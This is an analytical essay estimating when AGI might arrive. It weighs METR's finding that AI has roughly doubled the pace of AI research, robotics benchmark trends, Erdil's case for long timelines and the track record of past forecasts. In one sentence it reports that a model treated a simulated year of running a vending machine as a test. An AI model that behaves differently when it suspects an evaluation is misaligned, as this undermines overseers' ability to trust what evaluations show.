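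The public part of their case uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, or because its earlier scores were too low.

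*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives from the assessment. Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

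Overall progress is not the same as s, though. AI makes researchers faster but doesn't give them more chips, so doubling progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. To double it through software alone, she estimates, software has to improve two to three times as fast. In her simple model, the pace of software improvement is proportional to

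√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour therefore has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her final estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that about five times would be enough, and puts the figure in another group's model at about eight times.

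These numbers can also give a rough value of f for AI research itself. If labour is ten times faster and progress only doubles, then

f + (1 − f) / 10 = 1/2

and f is about 0.44. With labour five times faster, it is about 0.38. Cotra's own formula is different, since it lets extra labour partly replace experiments, so this is only an approximation. But it means that around two-fifths of the work behaves as if AI could not speed it up, in a field where nearly everything happens on computers. Robotics researchers need computing power too, and they also have to wait for parts and repair broken grippers, so their f is probably higher. If robotics gained the same twofold speed-up, ten years of work would take five.

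However, METR measured the twofold speed-up relative to 2024 and 2025, so robotics progress may already include part of it. A forecaster who bases P on the pace of late 2026 and then applies METR's factor would count part of the speed-up twice.

The assessment has also moved forecasts of D earlier. Before it came out, the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. All members now expect one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts don't cover physical work such as plumbing, so if AGI is defined to include it, they date only the first part of the formula.

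### Work that nobody can hurry

Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, argues that the slow parts of research will set its overall pace. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. On that view, D is around 2045.

He begins with Moravec's paradox. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he puts their advantage at about 1,000 times in translation and less than ten times in tasks like online research. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution prepared people to do well. Robots in 2026 fit this pattern. An attempt at one of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks takes about three minutes and costs about $12 in model fees, while three minutes of work by someone paid $20 an hour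 costs $1.

Erdil concludes that automating all remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains now doing it. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10²¹, or one part in 2,500 of that total. If computing prices keep falling at their usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, then in 20 years computers will have about ten times the capacity of all human brains. The estimate for a brain is very uncertain, and an error of a factor of 100 in either direction would move the date by many years.

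He also doubts that AI researchers could get round this limit by improving their own software, because they would run short of real-world data and computing power for experiments. He gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months within the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. A twofold speed-up at one company doesn't contradict that forecast. But he also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's assessment counts against this, since the acceleration began while most offices still worked much as before.

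Constantin thinks a system can master the physical world only by interacting with it, which is a more direct reason to expect a large f for physical work. The charger program supports her view, since practice in simulation alone was useless. But with free use of the real robot, the agent needed only a few hours to develop a reliable program, so the necessary physical interaction was short in that case.

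How long physical practice and testing take depends on whether many robots can share the work. Suppose a household robot needs a million hours of practice before people would trust it near children. A hundred robots would take about 14 months, and 10,000 robots would take four days. But manufacturers would first have to build the 10,000 robots, and factories take years to expand. Other delays are harder to shorten by dividing the work. Engineers can run a joint day and night to find out whether it lasts five years in a damp kitchen, but they cannot test a thousand joints for two days each and add up the results.

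Constantin once expected money to be a bottleneck for AI-trained robots, but now says that difficulty and expense don't permanently block something lucrative enough. This is relevant to f because a rich company can buy more robots, even if it can't make each one learn faster.

### If the missing ability is strategy

A lack of strategic abstraction would affect the date in two ways. Running a company is mostly digital work, so a model that can't do it has not reached D. A model that can't tell which research is worth doing will also speed up research less, so s will stay low.

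Suppose this pushes D back from 2028 to 2033 and holds s at 2 instead of 5. With P still at 2038 and f at 0.3, the date becomes

2033 + 5 × (0.3 + 0.7 / 2) = 2036.25

or early 2036 instead of mid-2032. That delay of nearly four years is slightly longer than the one from raising f to 0.7 in the original example. People who think current models lack both abilities should therefore worry about strategy at least as much as about robots, even if their definition of AGI includes both.

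The evidence so far suggests that models can speed up AI research without much strategic ability. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the doubling happened while models could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but could not independently run a medium-sized internet business. He infers that AI research is more like mathematics than entrepreneurship. *TasteVal* fits this, since Opus 5.5 chose experiments well when each one soon produced a result.

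That still leaves running a business. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but Understanding AI notes that at work it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing. Faster research will help with this only if researchers can measure the ability they want. Feedback on real business decisions is slow, so strategy has its own f. Researchers could use simulated companies instead, but Fable 5.2's simulated year running a vending machine showed that a model can treat a simulation as a test.

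AI could therefore take over most research and programming in 2027 or 2028, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but take much longer to replace a good manager. An AI that had reached only the first stage would probably be AGI under Mollick's definition, which covers intellectual tasks but not whole jobs. It would not meet Byrnes's definition, which includes starting and running a company.

### The record of forecasts

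Confident predictions that machines would soon match human abilities have a poor record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind the paradox, was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but these three are reason enough not to trust a forecast just because an eminent researcher made it.

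More recent forecasts have a mixed record. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the twelve prominent predictions it follows. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

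Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

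His figures include his own misses:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
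| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last of these comes from a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, and it was wrong by almost 28 years. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The error also makes the survey dates of 2047 and 2116 less credible, since researchers who misjudged mathematics so badly may have misjudged other kinds of work.

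Todd's findings and the Ledger's conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of forecasts. Most of the forecasts Todd grades are about test scores, which improved faster than forecasters expected, while most of the failed predictions in the Ledger are about jobs and expected change too soon. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. None of the forecasts he grades is about robots, so his findings give little direct reason to expect physical work to be automated early.

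Constantin predicted in 2023 that an AI able to pursue goals in the world was more than ten years away, which would be proved wrong only if someone built one before 2033. The forecast now looks weaker because models have improved at long projects and she has withdrawn part of her reasoning. Ruthenis's predictions about mathematics have held up poorly, and most of the rest are unresolved.

In 2024 the software engineer Steve Newman thought capable general-purpose agents were 5 to 40 years away, because he considered the current approach fundamentally limited. He expected language models to keep producing impressive results without getting much closer to such agents. If robust agents did start to improve rapidly, he said, people should treat it as a "blazing red alert" that far more powerful AI was coming soon. He also predicted that if training in mathematics and programming proved easy, the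 gains would not carry over to messy work like a marketing campaign.

His own test for an alarm has been at least partly met. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, and its projects include animation and design as well as code. But an agent that fails more than half of its projects is not robust, and his doubt about marketing campaigns still stands. Few other sceptics have said in advance what would change their minds, so it is hard to tell whether they are waiting for stronger evidence or would hold their view regardless.

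The forecasters with the shortest timelines have changed their minds often. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Lifland and his colleagues helped to write, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had meanwhile moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's assessment then implied that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

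Readers should not put much weight on the particular year when one report can move a median by more than a year. Still, it is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, and these forecasters publish their errors. Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because AI companies had been saying much the same for some time.

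### One year of robot progress, projected

Playground has published one of the few numerical forecasts for robots. The best general-purpose model now completes about 10% of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. Playground projects that within a year the best such model would complete about 90% if the pace since September continued, or about 25% if progress returned to the slower trend of the past two years.

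The gap between those outcomes is larger than it looks. A success rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Raising it to 90% multiplies those odds by 81, while raising it to 25% multiplies them by only 3.

The faster projection depends on about twelve weeks of data, during which the leading system's odds of beating the older π0 model doubled every five weeks. Over the previous two years, the odds had doubled about every five months. Doubling every five weeks for a year would multiply the odds by more than 1,000, compared with about 5 at the slower rate. Most of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days of each other, and dedicated robot controllers have stayed on the slower trend.

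Playground's own explanation for the jump is another reason for caution. If AI companies have only just started to train general-purpose models for robots, the first round of training may have brought easy gains that later rounds won't repeat. The companies may also be starting to invest more heavily, in which case much more progress could follow. A few more months of releases should help show which is happening.

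Even the slower trend is faster than many people would guess. If the odds of success tripled every year, the success rate would go from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90% in late 2030. This extrapolates a two-year trend for four more years, and a benchmark of fixed tasks covers much less than a plumber's working week. Still, anyone who puts P at 2038 has to explain why robots would need another seven or eight years after reaching 90%. The best explanation is probably reliability, since a robot cook with a 90% success rate would still ruin one dinner in ten, which is more than people would accept.

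### The best current case for long timelines

Someone can accept METR's finding and still expect AGI to take decades. The measured acceleration is in tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's result shrinks when other developers' models are included. AI research suits AI unusually well because its experiments run on computers and produce scores, unlike most work in the economy. Tamay Besiroglu, who ran Epoch AI with Erdil before the two founded the company Mechanize, told Patel that speaking of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines were very important, but so were many other changes.

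On this view, a fast researcher in a data centre will still be held up by outside delays, such as supply chains, safety approvals and customers who take a year to decide. Epoch AI recorded a debate between Erdil and a colleague whose timelines for some milestones differed by a factor of two or three. Much of their disagreement was over whether AI would transform the economy through superhuman researchers or by automating ordinary work. Someone who expects ordinary work to matter more will treat METR's assessment as evidence about a small part of the economy.

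Erdil's argument from revenue is easier to test. Wages for remote work in the United States come to about $7.4 trillion a year. He scales this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, and estimates that full automation of remote work corresponds to revenue of about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially from 2025, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

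So far, AI companies' revenue growth has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger share of the total, so the overall growth rate could rise even if neither company's did.

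Erdil can still be right about the date, even on the same figures. To grow from $100 billion to $20 trillion, revenue has to double between seven and eight times. At 8-fold growth a year, the fastest on record, each doubling takes four months, and AI companies would get there in early 2029. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% after each doubling, as Erdil assumed for Nvidia, the eighth doubling would take about four years, and revenue would not reach $20 trillion until about 2037. An ordinary slowdown would therefore add more than eight years, not counting any wait for robots.
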